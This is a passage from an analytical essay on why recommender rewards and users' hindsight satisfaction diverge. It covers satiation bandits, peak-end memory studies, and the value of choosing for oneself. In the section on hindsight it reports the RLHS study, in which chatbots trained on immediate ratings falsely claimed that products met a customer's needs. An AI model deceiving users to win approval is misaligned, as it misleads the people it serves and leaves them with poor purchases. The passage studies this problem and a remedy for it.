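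The main problem with the reply is that people's choices sometimes conflict. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, in which customers watched films in an order that didn't match the preferences they had shown when queuing them. Someone who queues a documentary but keeps watching comedies instead has made conflicting choices. Revealed preference needs a further rule to decide which choice counts, and the two-self models supply one by using the more reflective one.

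Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers got people to stop using social media. On the whole, the participants did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. That is hard to explain if time spent on a service is a good measure of its value. But giving up a service is a much bigger change than seeing a different ranking, and the field tests on Twitter and at Meta, discussed later, bear more directly on ranking.

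Anwar and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by arguing that any recommender has to serve either the impulsive self or the reflective one, so serving the impulsive self isn't neutral. They suggest letting users choose between the two kinds of recommender at the start, and expect that people would always pick the one that resists temptation. That prediction follows from their assumption that the reflective self would make the choice, which a platform could test fairly easily.

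I think the reply succeeds against the broad claim that behaviour is weak evidence of value, but it doesn't justify maximizing whatever engagement is easiest to count. Agarwal and colleagues in effect still rely on revealed preference, applying it to the decision to come back, which people are more likely to have thought about than the decision to watch one more video.

### Why this view cannot explain the comics result

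The comics bandits learned from ratings, which Anwar and colleagues assume reflect enrichment better than choices do. Sessions had a fixed length, so a series that left readers wanting more could not prolong them, and the bandits gave readers no menu from which to pick the more tempting option. If the whole problem were misleading behaviour, using ratings should have removed much of the problem.

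The point about engagement levelling off applies here in one respect. The final survey question is rather like a click, because a reader who loved the sequence and one who merely thought it suited her both count as a single yes. A condition could therefore earn a higher reward by collecting extra rating points from readers who would have said yes anyway, without raising hindsight satisfaction. But that difference would come from how the two scores are added up across readers, and would not show that either score misrepresents what anyone wanted.

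Temptation could still have affected the ratings. For instance, readers might have given a gag strip an 8 while laughing and thought less of it half an hour later. The experiment did not measure temptation, so it cannot confirm this. Even if it did happen, a theory about behaviour and value does not explain why two stated opinions would differ.

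## Second view: preferences change while recommendations are being made

The comics bandits treated each reader's liking for a series as a fixed quantity to be estimated. On the second view, that assumption is the mistake. How much someone enjoys an item depends on what they have just seen, so every recommendation changes the value of the next one. The most familiar case is satiation. Someone who loves pizza enjoys it less at dinner if they had it for lunch. Repetition can also raise enjoyment, as when a listener comes to like a style of music by hearing more of it.

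### The same strips in two orders

CYCLE and REPEAT differed only in order, with CYCLE rotating through the series and REPEAT showing them in blocks of ten. If preferences were fixed, each series should have received the same average rating in both groups, apart from chance. Liu and colleagues tested this by calculating, for each series k,

τₖ = average rating of series k in CYCLE − average rating of series k in REPEAT

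They then ran a permutation test to judge whether chance could explain the differences. If order has no effect, it doesn't matter which group a reader landed in. The test therefore shuffles the readers between two groups of the original sizes, recalculates τ, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

In the table, a positive number means readers rated the series higher in CYCLE. Heavy readers are those who said in the background survey that they read comics daily, and light readers are the rest.

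| Series | All readers | 95% interval | p-value | Heavy readers | Light readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nick Anderson* (liberal politics) | 0.573 | 0.301 to 0.837 | < 0.001 | −0.664 | 1.475 |
| *Lisa Benson* (conservative politics) | 0.445 | 0.158 to 0.744 | 0.004 | −0.694 | 1.274 |
| *Baldo* (family) | 0.290 | 0.042 to 0.549 | 0.025 | −0.394 | 0.784 |
| *The Argyle Sweater* (gags) | 0.132 | −0.096 to 0.371 | 0.275 | −0.556 | 0.635 |
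| *The Born Loser* (office) | 0.047 | −0.196 to 0.290 | 0.694 | −0.647 | 0.552 |

Running five tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance, so Liu and colleagues applied Holm's correction, which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value and a looser one for each larger p-value. At an overall level of 0.1, the thresholds for the three smallest p-values are 0.02, 0.025 and 0.033, and the two political series and *Baldo* pass. At the more usual level of 0.05, *Baldo* would fail.

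The intervals are probably too narrow, because Liu and colleagues computed them by resampling individual ratings, as if ten ratings from one reader were as informative as one rating from each of ten readers. But some people rate everything high and others rate everything low. If each reader's ratings were independent, nearly all totals would fall within about 30 points of the average, but the range printed for CYCLE is 216 to 417. Shuffling whole readers, as the paper describes, would avoid the problem. However, the printed p-values almost exactly match those implied by the narrow intervals, so the shuffling may have treated ratings separately too.

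CYCLE's advantage over the whole session was 14.9 points. Its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), estimated roughly from the spread of readers' totals, is about 12. By this estimate, the experiment does not rule out that order had no effect on the average reader.

The contrast between heavy and light readers is larger. Over fifty strips, light readers gave CYCLE about 47 points more than REPEAT, and heavy readers gave it about 30 points less. This 77-point difference is roughly three times its standard error. Liu and colleagues suggest that light readers may want variety because they are still exploring their interests, or that the two kinds of reader tire of a series at different rates. Heavy readers may also enjoy staying with one set of characters.

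This finding also needs some caution. Liu and colleagues split the readers as a follow-up to the main test, and they could have used any of three other questions in the background survey to do it. Only 33 heavy readers saw either sequence. Each person rated all five series, so a few generous raters among the 16 heavy readers in REPEAT would have shifted every number in that column. Among light readers, the gap between CYCLE and REPEAT widened as the session went on, as it would if satiation were building up. Among heavy readers, the gap stayed about the same, which could mean that the REPEAT group rated more generously from the start.

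Even a reliable difference would not by itself prove satiation. If readers grew tired over the half-hour, the tiredness would hurt the last series and help the first under REPEAT, but would be spread evenly under CYCLE. This effect would roughly cancel out across the five series, though, and all five averages favour CYCLE. The differences are also larger for the two political series than for the other three, perhaps because ten political cartoons in a row are more wearing than ten gags.

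### A model of satiation and recovery

Four of the comics study's five authors had already built a bandit model of satiation. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each item a satiation level s. It starts at zero, and after the first showing it changes every round:

next s = γ · (s + u)

enjoyment = b − λ · s

Here u is 1 if the algorithm has just shown the item and 0 otherwise. The carry-over γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that lasts into the next round. The base enjoyment b is how much a user with no satiation enjoys the item, and λ is the weight on satiation. The full model adds random noise to s.

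Suppose b is 8, λ is 2 and γ is 0.5. The user's enjoyment of the first showing is 8. Satiation, s, then rises to 0.5, so enjoyment drops to 7 if the item is shown again straight away. After that second showing, s is 0.75, and enjoyment of a third is 6.5. If the algorithm keeps showing the item every round, s approaches 1, the solution of s = 0.5 · (s + 1), and enjoyment approaches 6. If the algorithm shows the item only every second round, satiation fades for an extra round between showings, and s at each showing approaches one third, the solution of s = 0.25 · (s + 1).

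| Item shown | 1st showing | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6 |
| Every second round | 8 | 7.5 | 7.38 | 7.34 | 7.33 |

Real comics readers seem to have tired much more slowly. With the same carry-over and the same weight of 2 for every series, the model would put CYCLE about 1.5 points per strip above REPEAT. The actual difference was 0.3, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.4. Light readers would need a weight of about 1.2. For heavy readers, the weight would have to be negative, which the model does not allow because it cannot represent an item becoming more welcome with repetition.

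Over a session of fifty strips, even a weight of 0.4 would take 18 or 19 points off the total of a bandit that stayed with one series, but less than one point off CYCLE's. Satiation could therefore have cancelled most of what explore-then-commit and UCB gained by finding each reader's favourite, which may be why they beat CYCLE by so little. This calculation depends on the assumed carry-over and on a CYCLE–REPEAT difference that may be due to chance.

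Other models make different assumptions about recovery. In *Rotting Bandits* (2017), an item's average reward can fall but never rise with repeated showings, and rest does not restore it. That could suit a joke that is funny once. *Recharging Bandits* (2018), by Immorlica and Robert Kleinberg, instead makes the expected reward depend on the time since the last showing. The reward rises with rest, by less and less each round, but the model does not distinguish an item shown twice in a row from one shown ten times. Rebounding bandits cover both repetition and recovery, because s depends on the whole history of showings.

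All three models treat items separately, but a reader who is tired of one political cartoonist probably doesn't want to see another. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the 2021 paper. In *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023), how much a user enjoys one type of content depends on a hidden state that other types also affect.

### Why the best fixed arm is the wrong yardstick

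Regret normally compares an algorithm's reward with the reward from showing the single best item every time. When users tire of repeated items (satiation), the best sequence usually mixes items, so an algorithm can match that benchmark and still serve the user badly.

For example, suppose item A is the one in the table and item B is always worth 6. Over fifty rounds, showing only A gives a total of 304 and showing only B gives 300, so A is the best fixed arm. Alternating between them gives about 334. An algorithm that always shows A therefore has no regret against the best fixed arm, even though it collects about 30 points less than alternating would.

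Choosing whichever item is more enjoyable at the moment doesn't help. A's value falls towards 6 but never reaches it, so this greedy rule would show A every time, even with all the numbers known. Showing B instead would lower enjoyment slightly at first and raise it only later, after A has had a rest. Liu and colleagues construct a similar case in the 2021 paper. They also prove that the greedy rule is optimal when all items have the same base enjoyment, carry-over and weight, and that it then goes through the items in turn, as CYCLE did.

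Whether a greedy rule is good enough depends on how people's enjoyment recovers. If it never recovers, waiting gains nothing, and *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) confirms that the best policy with known rewards is greedy in every round. According to *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021), a greedy rule gets at least half of the best possible total in the recharging model but can do arbitrarily badly in a broader model.

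An adaptive reference policy chooses each item based on what the user has already seen. In the comics paper, Liu and colleagues recommend using one whenever researchers measure regret for changing preferences. The 2021 paper uses a version that plans a fixed number of rounds ahead. At the start of each block of rounds, the reference starts from the state the algorithm has left the user in and finds the best plan for that block. Total regret is the sum, over all blocks, of the reference's reward minus the algorithm's.

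The length of the block matters a great deal. Here is the regret of always showing A in the example.

| Reference policy | Regret over fifty rounds |
|---|---|
| Best fixed arm | 0 |
| Adaptive, one round ahead | 0 |
| Adaptive, two rounds ahead | about 23 |
| Adaptive, whole session | at least 30 |

Looking one round ahead reveals no problem, because A is always the better choice for the next round. Looking two rounds ahead does reveal one, because once the user is thoroughly tired of A, showing B and then a rested A is worth 13, while showing A twice is worth only 12. But a comparison over a short block leaves out the harm from earlier mistakes. If an algorithm has already bored the user, the reference starts with a bored user too, so only a plan for the whole session counts all the harm.

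Longer plans are harder to compute. With five items and thirty rounds, Liu and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds to find the best plan. Planning at most fifteen rounds at a time took less than two seconds per plan and earned similar totals. Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai (2022) study a related model in which an item's reward recovers while the item isn't shown. In *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs*, they report that finding the best plan is NP-hard even when every reward is known, so no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows.

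A more practical difficulty is that researchers can't get the adaptive reference's total directly from a log. The log records how much the user enjoyed the sequence they saw, but the adaptive reference would have shown them a different one. Researchers have to estimate how much the user would have enjoyed that other sequence, so the regret they report is only as accurate as their model of satiation.

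To estimate satiation, the algorithm in the 2021 paper shows each item several times in a row and fits γ and λ to the falling rewards before planning ahead. In a session of fifty strips, it would show about three consecutive strips from each series before any planning. It treats the reward from the first showing as the item's exact base enjoyment. But in the comics study, a reader's first rating of a series also reflected how good that particular strip was, and three ratings are far too few to separate the strip's quality from the effect of satiation. Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm only in simulations. A real service would probably have to pool data from many users, though the contrast between heavy and light readers suggests that it should not pool everyone together.

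### What satiation leaves unexplained

Satiation can explain why a bandit collects less reward than it could have. It less easily explains why reward and hindsight satisfaction disagree. A reader who is tired of a comic series should also rate its next strip lower, so the total reward already reflects their boredom.

REPEAT scored lower than CYCLE on both measures, so if satiation caused these differences, it moved both scores in the same direction. Neither difference is conclusive on its own. The gap in hindsight satisfaction is about 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10. Still, the comparison gives no sign that satiation makes the two scores disagree.

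This view predicts a disagreement between ratings and hindsight answers only with a further assumption, such as that readers took the final question to be about their lasting tastes. Someone bored after forty strips from her favourite series could then give lower ratings but still agree that the sequence had captured her preferences. But this assumption predicts equal hindsight satisfaction for CYCLE and REPEAT, because they contained the same strips and so matched any reader's lasting tastes equally well.

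Alternatively, ratings may understate the boredom. A reader might give a strip a 7 because it is clever, even though she wishes the series would end, and mention the boredom only when asked about the whole sequence. Sequences with more variety would then do better in hindsight than their ratings suggest. CYCLE fits this fairly well, but Thompson sampling does not, because it explored more than the other three bandits and still had the lowest hindsight satisfaction of the four.

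Both assumptions are about how people answer questions and could be true even if preferences were fixed. They lead towards the third view, that people do not judge a sequence by adding up its moments.

A direct test would randomly assign people to an ordinary bandit or to one that plans for satiation, and collect both their momentary ratings and their final verdict. If satiation caused the disagreement, the ranking by reward should move closer to the ranking by final verdict once the algorithms accounted for satiation. If the planning bandit earned more reward but the rankings still differed, something else would have to be the cause.

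### Tests on users since 2023

Much of the later work was not tested on live users. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model a user whose interest falls with consumption and recovers during breaks. They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, in which too much hunting eventually leaves the predators with nothing to eat. Their algorithm aims to increase long-term engagement by deciding when to suggest a break instead of another item, and it often came close to the best possible result on simulated users built from two real datasets. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) examines the opposite risk, that a recommender pushes too much novelty. The study used existing logs of film and music use and leaves tests with users to future work.

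The language app Duolingo had already tested the basic idea in the field. It analysed about 200 million practice reminders and found that a message was more persuasive when the learner had not seen it before, according to its article *hi its duo the ai behind the meme* (2020). An ordinary bandit would have kept sending the most effective message until it stopped working. Yancey and Settles describe the replacement in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*. It lowers a message's score after the message is sent, then lets the score recover. Duolingo says learners were completing lessons more often within weeks. The reward was a completed lesson, so the result only measures how well the reminders prompted practice, and learners may have found the effective ones just as irritating.

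The largest test since 2023 took place on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. In *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) first looked at logs from tens of millions of users. After people had watched many videos from one category, they were less likely to watch another from that category than one from a different category. Part of this drop may have occurred because the later videos were weaker, since a good recommender shows its best matches first.

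Li and colleagues then built a recommender that compares each candidate video with the user's recent ones, predicts how tired the user will be of the candidate, and subtracts this prediction from the video's score. Because the logs don't record fatigue directly, they took real viewing histories, replaced some of the recent videos with copies of the candidate, and trained the system to predict more fatigue for the altered histories.

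In a seven-day randomised trial with millions of users, the new recommender increased time in the app by 0.300%, the number of videos played by 0.466%, and the number of categories watched by 0.408%, compared with an earlier one. These results make it plausible that satiation affects what people do on a real platform. They don't isolate its effect, because the two systems also differed in several other ways, and Li and colleagues tested the separate parts only on stored data.

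Li and colleagues present the trial as a test of whether the system improved satisfaction, but they measured only engagement and the similarity of consecutive videos in the feed, which fell by 0.136%. A user who got more variety and stayed longer may have enjoyed the session more. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content, a user who had meant to stop could also stay those extra minutes. The trial did not include a survey that could distinguish these two cases.

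## Third view: a remembered sequence is not the sum of its moments

Reward and hindsight satisfaction could disagree even if readers' tastes never changed and every rating they gave was accurate. On the third view, they disagree because the reward is the sum of a reader's ratings, which gives every strip the same weight, while she judges the whole session from memory. Some strips come to mind more easily than others, and she may not add anything up at all.

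The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called these quantities experienced utility and remembered utility. Experienced utility is how good or bad each moment feels at the time, added up over the episode. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the episode to have been. Both concern pleasure or pain, so "utility" has a narrower meaning here than in the models of engagement. Cumulative reward in the comics study is close to experienced utility because it adds up momentary ratings. The final question is closer to remembered utility, although it asked about preferences rather than enjoyment.

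Kahneman and his co-authors found that people judging a past episode rely heavily on its most intense moment and its last one, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. In its simplest form, the rule averages the two. The researchers also found that an episode's length makes surprisingly little difference to the judgment, an effect they called duration neglect.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an early demonstration by Varey and Kahneman. They showed people sets of discomfort ratings, supposedly given every five minutes by someone going through an unpleasant experience, such as loud drilling. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though it adds five more minutes of discomfort. The total rises from 15 to 19, but the average of the highest and last ratings falls from 8 to 6.

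### Ten ratings, added up and remembered

The same rule can reverse the ranking of two comics sessions. Each row of the table is a short session, and the scale allows half points for simplicity.

| Session | Ratings | Total | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 60 | 8 |
| Steady | 6.5 ten times | 65 | 6.5 |
| Falling | 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 60 | 6 |
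| Rising, plus one more strip | 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 5 | 65 | 6.5 |

A bandit that maximizes cumulative reward would choose the steady session over the rising one, but a reader who remembers by the peak-end rule would prefer the rising one, even though she rated every strip honestly. The falling session has the same total as the rising one, but she would remember it as the worst of the four. In the last row, an extra strip that she finds middling adds 5 to the total but makes the ending worse.

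The ranking of the two sessions can reverse even if people follow the rule only loosely. Suppose a reader's remembered rating gives weight 1 − w to her average rating and weight w to the average of her peak and final ratings. The rising session then scores 6 + 2w, while the steady one scores 6.5 for any w. The rising session scores higher when w is above a quarter, so a reader could rely mostly on her average and still disagree with the total.

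### Cold water and colonoscopies

Kahneman and colleagues tested whether the rule could lead people to choose more pain over less. In the short trial, 32 male students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps gradually warmed the water to about 15°C, which most of them still found unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials. Average discomfort, which students reported on a meter from 0 to 14, was about 8.4 after a minute in both trials and fell by 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds.

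The students expected a third trial and had to choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long one, which contained all the pain of the short trial and more. The better ending seems to have mattered, since 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a second version without the meter, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial, so rating each moment probably didn't cause the effect.

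Most students knew which trial had lasted longer, but knowing this had little bearing on their choices. Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the longer trial a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds in the water would have chosen to stay in for another 30.

In a 1996 study outside the laboratory, Redelmeier and Kahneman followed 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up hardened masses in the body. According to a summary by Shadmehr (2013), patients rated their pain every minute and judged the total pain an hour after the procedure. Their judgements correlated with the worst pain and with the pain in the last three minutes. Although the colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 67 minutes, patients did not remember long procedures as especially unpleasant.

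This study could show only that memories and endings were correlated. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before.

| | Usual procedure | Added ending |
|---|---|---|
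| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients given the milder ending rated their memory of the procedure half a point better, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Most patients had received sedatives or painkillers, but adjusting for this left the difference unchanged. The return rates are weaker evidence. In the trial's principal analysis, which was unadjusted, the difference in return rates could easily be due to chance. It became significant only after adjustment for patients' history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found.

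The trial also complicates the peak-end rule, because remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33). Its correlation with duration was only 0.10. Total pain is average pain multiplied by duration, so these patients' memories differed from the total more because they neglected duration than because they neglected the ordinary moments.

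### Songs, films and ordinary days

Later research supports the peak-end rule as a way to predict memories, but less clearly as a description of how people form them. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of many studies and found a large peak-end effect under all the conditions it examined. The effect was stronger than those of an episode's duration, beginning or least intense moment.

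The peak, end and average of an experience tend to rise and fall together. An evening with a wonderful high point is usually good on the whole, so a prediction from peak and end can succeed even if people take every moment into account. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that the average, peak and end of people's real-time ratings each helped predict how they remembered a demanding mental task, while the total did not.

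Pleasant and varied experiences are a better comparison for comics than pain is. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 people short, plotless film clips, some pleasant, such as penguins at play, and some horrible, such as an amputation. Each clip came in two versions, one three times as long as the other. A weighted average of the peak and final ratings predicted people's overall judgements well, and including the clip's length did not improve the prediction.

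The results for music are more mixed. In *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014) played 11 complete, unfamiliar songs to 54 psychology students, who reported the intensity of their emotions throughout each song and then gave it an overall score. The overall scores depended mainly on the average intensity, but the peaks and the end also contributed. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that listeners keep a running average and give some moments extra weight. They also point out that almost all the support for the peak-end rule comes from negative experiences. Studies of meals, for instance, have not confirmed it.

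A film with a plot seems to fit the rule even less. In *From Experience to Memory* (Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues, 2019), 40 students watched a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes. Averages across the whole film predicted their overall ratings better than the peak and end did. However, the students rated the scenes from memory after the film, which may have brought those ratings closer to their overall opinion.

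The test also compared viewers of almost the same film, so it addressed why one viewer remembered it more fondly than another. That doesn't necessarily show which of two sequences people will remember more fondly, which is what a recommender's designer wants to know. In the same data, the typical overall rating was about 5.9, closer to the average of peak and end (5.5) than to the average of all scenes (4.9).

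The influence of peaks and ends also depends on the intensity of the experience and the delay before people judge it. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that this influence weakens over several weeks. It also describes research in three countries where people's opinion of a whole day followed the average of its moments, weighted by how long each lasted, and how the day ended had little effect. Half an hour of comic strips is probably closer in intensity to an ordinary day than to a colonoscopy.

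### What the comics readers could remember

Duration neglect cannot explain the comics result, because every session had fifty strips. With the length fixed, ranking the conditions by total gives the same order as ranking them by average. The third view can therefore explain the result only if readers gave some strips extra weight.

Most readers probably rated at least one of their fifty strips near the top of the scale. If so, their peaks were similar, and under the peak-end rule any large difference in hindsight satisfaction would have to come from the endings. But CYCLE and REPEAT, the two fixed sequences, ended on the same strip, the tenth from the fifth series. The rule therefore gives little reason to expect the gap of 14 percentage points between them, unless "the end" covers more than one strip. REPEAT's readers finished with ten strips from one series, so their last few minutes may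 have been duller, but then satiation would be part of the explanation.

The rule doesn't easily explain the contrast between explore-then-commit and ε-greedy either. Suppose peaks and ends make up a quarter of what people remember, and both groups had equal peaks. ε-greedy's readers would then remember the sequence more favorably only if they had rated their last strip about two points higher than explore-then-commit's readers did. A difference that large seems unlikely, because both algorithms were mostly showing each reader's leading series by then.

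Liu and colleagues compared reward and hindsight satisfaction only at the group level, but they released the data. Another researcher could use it to check whether a reader's average rating, highest rating or last few ratings best predicted whether she said she was satisfied in hindsight.

The survey did test memory directly. Liu and colleagues showed each participant three strips and asked whether they had read them. They then showed three strips the participant had read and asked whether they had rated each one five or above.

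| Condition | Correct on which strips they had read | Correct on whether they had rated them five or above |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | 93.16% | 76.92% |
| Self-selected | 91.89% | 71.17% |
| Thompson sampling | 92.42% | 70.45% |
| UCB | 90.00% | 70.00% |
| ε-greedy | 90.24% | 69.92% |
| CYCLE | 90.00% | 69.16% |
| REPEAT | 90.35% | 57.89% |

Readers remembered what they had read much better than how they had rated it. Even the 70% score may overstate how well they remembered their ratings. The average rating was above 6, so a reader who had forgotten everything could well have scored 70% or more by always answering "five or above".

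Given these results, readers probably did not answer the final question by recalling their ratings and adding them up. But the verdict could still have followed the ratings closely. A reader who kept a running impression, as Schäfer and colleagues suggest listeners do, would not need to remember whether she gave a strip a 4 or a 6.

REPEAT's readers remembered their ratings least well and had the lowest reward and hindsight satisfaction. Liu and colleagues suggest that readers may be less attentive when they enjoy a session less. Yet these readers recognised the strips as well as most other groups did, so perhaps seeing ten strips in a row from one series made the ratings harder to tell apart.

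The difference may also be due to chance, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the groups differ. REPEAT scored 13 points below the Self-selected group, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 point above it to 28 points below. The p-value of 0.04 was the smallest of six comparisons and would not be significant after the correction for multiple tests that they used elsewhere in the paper.

### Which judgement should count

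If the sum and the recollection differ, a designer has to decide which to optimize. The argument for the sum is that people live through every moment, including the ones they later forget. The students who preferred the longer cold-water trial still felt its extra half-minute of discomfort. A platform that aimed only for good memories could show forty dull strips, then ten excellent ones, and earn a high score for a mostly dull half-hour.

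The argument for asking people afterwards is partly practical, because they use their memories to decide what to do next. In the colonoscopy trial, patients' memories significantly predicted who would return, but none of the real-time pain measures did. Of the patients who ranked the procedure the worst on a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% came back, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the least bad. Daily Philosophy's *The Memories of Our Experiences* describes this as a split between an experiencing self that suffers and a remembering self that makes the decisions. The remembering self differs from the reflective self in the first view, because a later judgement isn't always more careful.

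Looking back can also reveal things that no single rating contains. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) argues that the value of a sequence is not the sum of the values of its items. A long run of weak videos may feel like a waste of time even though each one adds a little to the total. The value may also depend on how varied the items are, so someone who says that a playlist had too little variety may still remember how much she liked the songs.

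Kahneman and colleagues leave the dispute open. They imagine a doctor who could make a patient remember a procedure as less unpleasant by adding a period of milder pain at the end. Few patients would agree to this if the doctor explained it beforehand. But most people who had tried both versions would probably choose the longer one, and we normally trust choices that come from experience.

Whether to trust the sum of the moments or the later judgement may depend on what the later judgement adds or leaves out. The students who chose the longer trial overlooked its length and learned nothing new by looking back, so the sum seems the better guide in their case. The later judgement seems better when users complain about variety, because that complaint draws on the whole sequence. A platform could test doubtful cases by showing people a chart of their own ratings and asking for their verdict again.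 If many changed their minds, the first verdict was probably partly due to faulty memory.

### When hindsight brings new facts

A later judgement deserves much more weight when the person has learned something in the meantime. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using chatbots that help people choose products, restaurants and courses. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people rate highly. People usually give these ratings straight away, before they know how the advice will turn out.

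In the shopping task, a customer buys one of three products or none. The chatbot can see all the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. One customer wanted a screen with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the products had it, although neither did. A customer who believes this will be pleased with the conversation but disappointed after buying either product.

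Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by how well it turned out. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scores 0.8.

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose but this score fell, eventually below zero. Liang and colleagues then had the evaluator rate the chatbot only after the customer had made a choice and a language model had simulated the result. Under this method, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), satisfaction and the purchase score both rose. A language model played the customer and the evaluator during training, but an online study with human participants also found that RLHS improved both measures.

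The method works because an immediate rating depends partly on what the customer expects to happen, and a chatbot can raise those expectations by making things up. It cannot change the simulated result this way, because the model that produces the result does not have to see the conversation. Even if that model makes mistakes, the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

The comics readers, by contrast, had already read each strip when they rated it, and nothing later in the session would reveal that it had been less funny than it seemed. The survey also came straight after the last strip, so there was no time for consequences to appear. The success of RLHS is therefore no reason to assume that readers' final verdicts were better informed than their ratings. For a recipe recommender, though, it would make sense to ask users again after they had eaten the meal.

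The comics readers did learn what the sequence contained as they went along. A reader could not know at the tenth strip how often her favourite series would appear, but she knew by the fiftieth, and this was relevant to whether the sequence had captured her preferences. Such facts might make people answer a specific question differently from a general one. In research on well-being, the psychologist Mitja Back and his co-authors (2025) found that the influence of peaks and ends depended on whether the question about the past was general or specific. The peak-end studies mostly asked about total pain or overall pleasure, so a rule that predicts those answers well might not predict a yes-or-no answer about preferences.

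## Fourth view: people judge a sequence better when they chose it

People may care about who picks the items as well as which items they get. A reader who chooses her own comics could enjoy each strip as much as someone who receives the same strips from an algorithm, and still judge the session more favourably afterwards. Adding up ratings would miss this difference, because each rating covers only the strip, not how it was chosen.

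The comics study offers some support for this view. The Self-selected readers, who picked each series themselves, had the highest hindsight satisfaction and were the most eager to keep choosing. In the final survey, Liu and colleagues asked all the readers whether they preferred to receive recommendations or select comics themselves.

| Condition | Preferred to choose | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selected | 53 of 74 | 71.62% |
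| Thompson sampling | 30 of 44 | 68.18% |
| REPEAT | 25 of 38 | 65.79% |
| CYCLE | 25 of 40 | 62.50% |
| Explore-then-commit | 23 of 39 | 58.97% |
| ε-greedy | 24 of 41 | 58.54% |
| UCB | 20 of 40 | 50.00% |

Of the 242 readers who received recommendations, 147 (61%) would rather have chosen for themselves. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 61% and 72% about one time in thirteen. The gap between the Self-selected group and UCB is harder to attribute to chance, but it is the widest of six possible comparisons. UCB's readers were the least eager to choose but ranked only fifth in hindsight satisfaction, so greater willingness to let an algorithm choose did not mean greater satisfaction with its choices.

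The evidence that choosing raised hindsight satisfaction is weaker still. The share who were satisfied was 81% among the Self-selected readers and 74% among everyone else, a difference of about 7 points with a standard error of about 5. When Liu and colleagues compared the Self-selected group with each of the others, only REPEAT was significantly lower. They report a p-value below 0.01 for that comparison, but their 95% interval for the difference comes within 0.6 points of zero. A standard test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, which would not be significant after Holm's correction for six comparisons.

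### Why someone who chose might say yes

Part of the value of control seems to be that it gets people better films. In *MovieExplorer* (2018), a field test of a film recommender, 1,950 users tried a tool that let them steer towards the films they wanted, and they were less satisfied with versions whose controls were fake. If feeling in charge were enough, fake controls should have worked about as well, at least until users noticed. This casts some doubt on the simplest explanation for the difference, if it is real, which is that people value control for its own sake. Better films would also get higher ratings, and the Self-selected comics readers did rate their strips slightly higher than the average recommended reader did, by about five points over the session.

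Another possibility is that people misremember their options in favour of what they chose. Someone who buys a house may later remember it as having the wonderful view that belonged to the house she turned down. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) reviews a dozen papers on such errors. In one experiment, Benney and Henkel gave 172 adults descriptions of options such as restaurants and cinemas, and tested their memory half an hour later. People who had chosen freely misremembered the descriptions in favour of their choice. People who had just been assigned an option did not, and if anything their memories favoured the other one. But people who believed the researchers had assigned the option in their best interest misremembered in its favour about as much as the choosers did.

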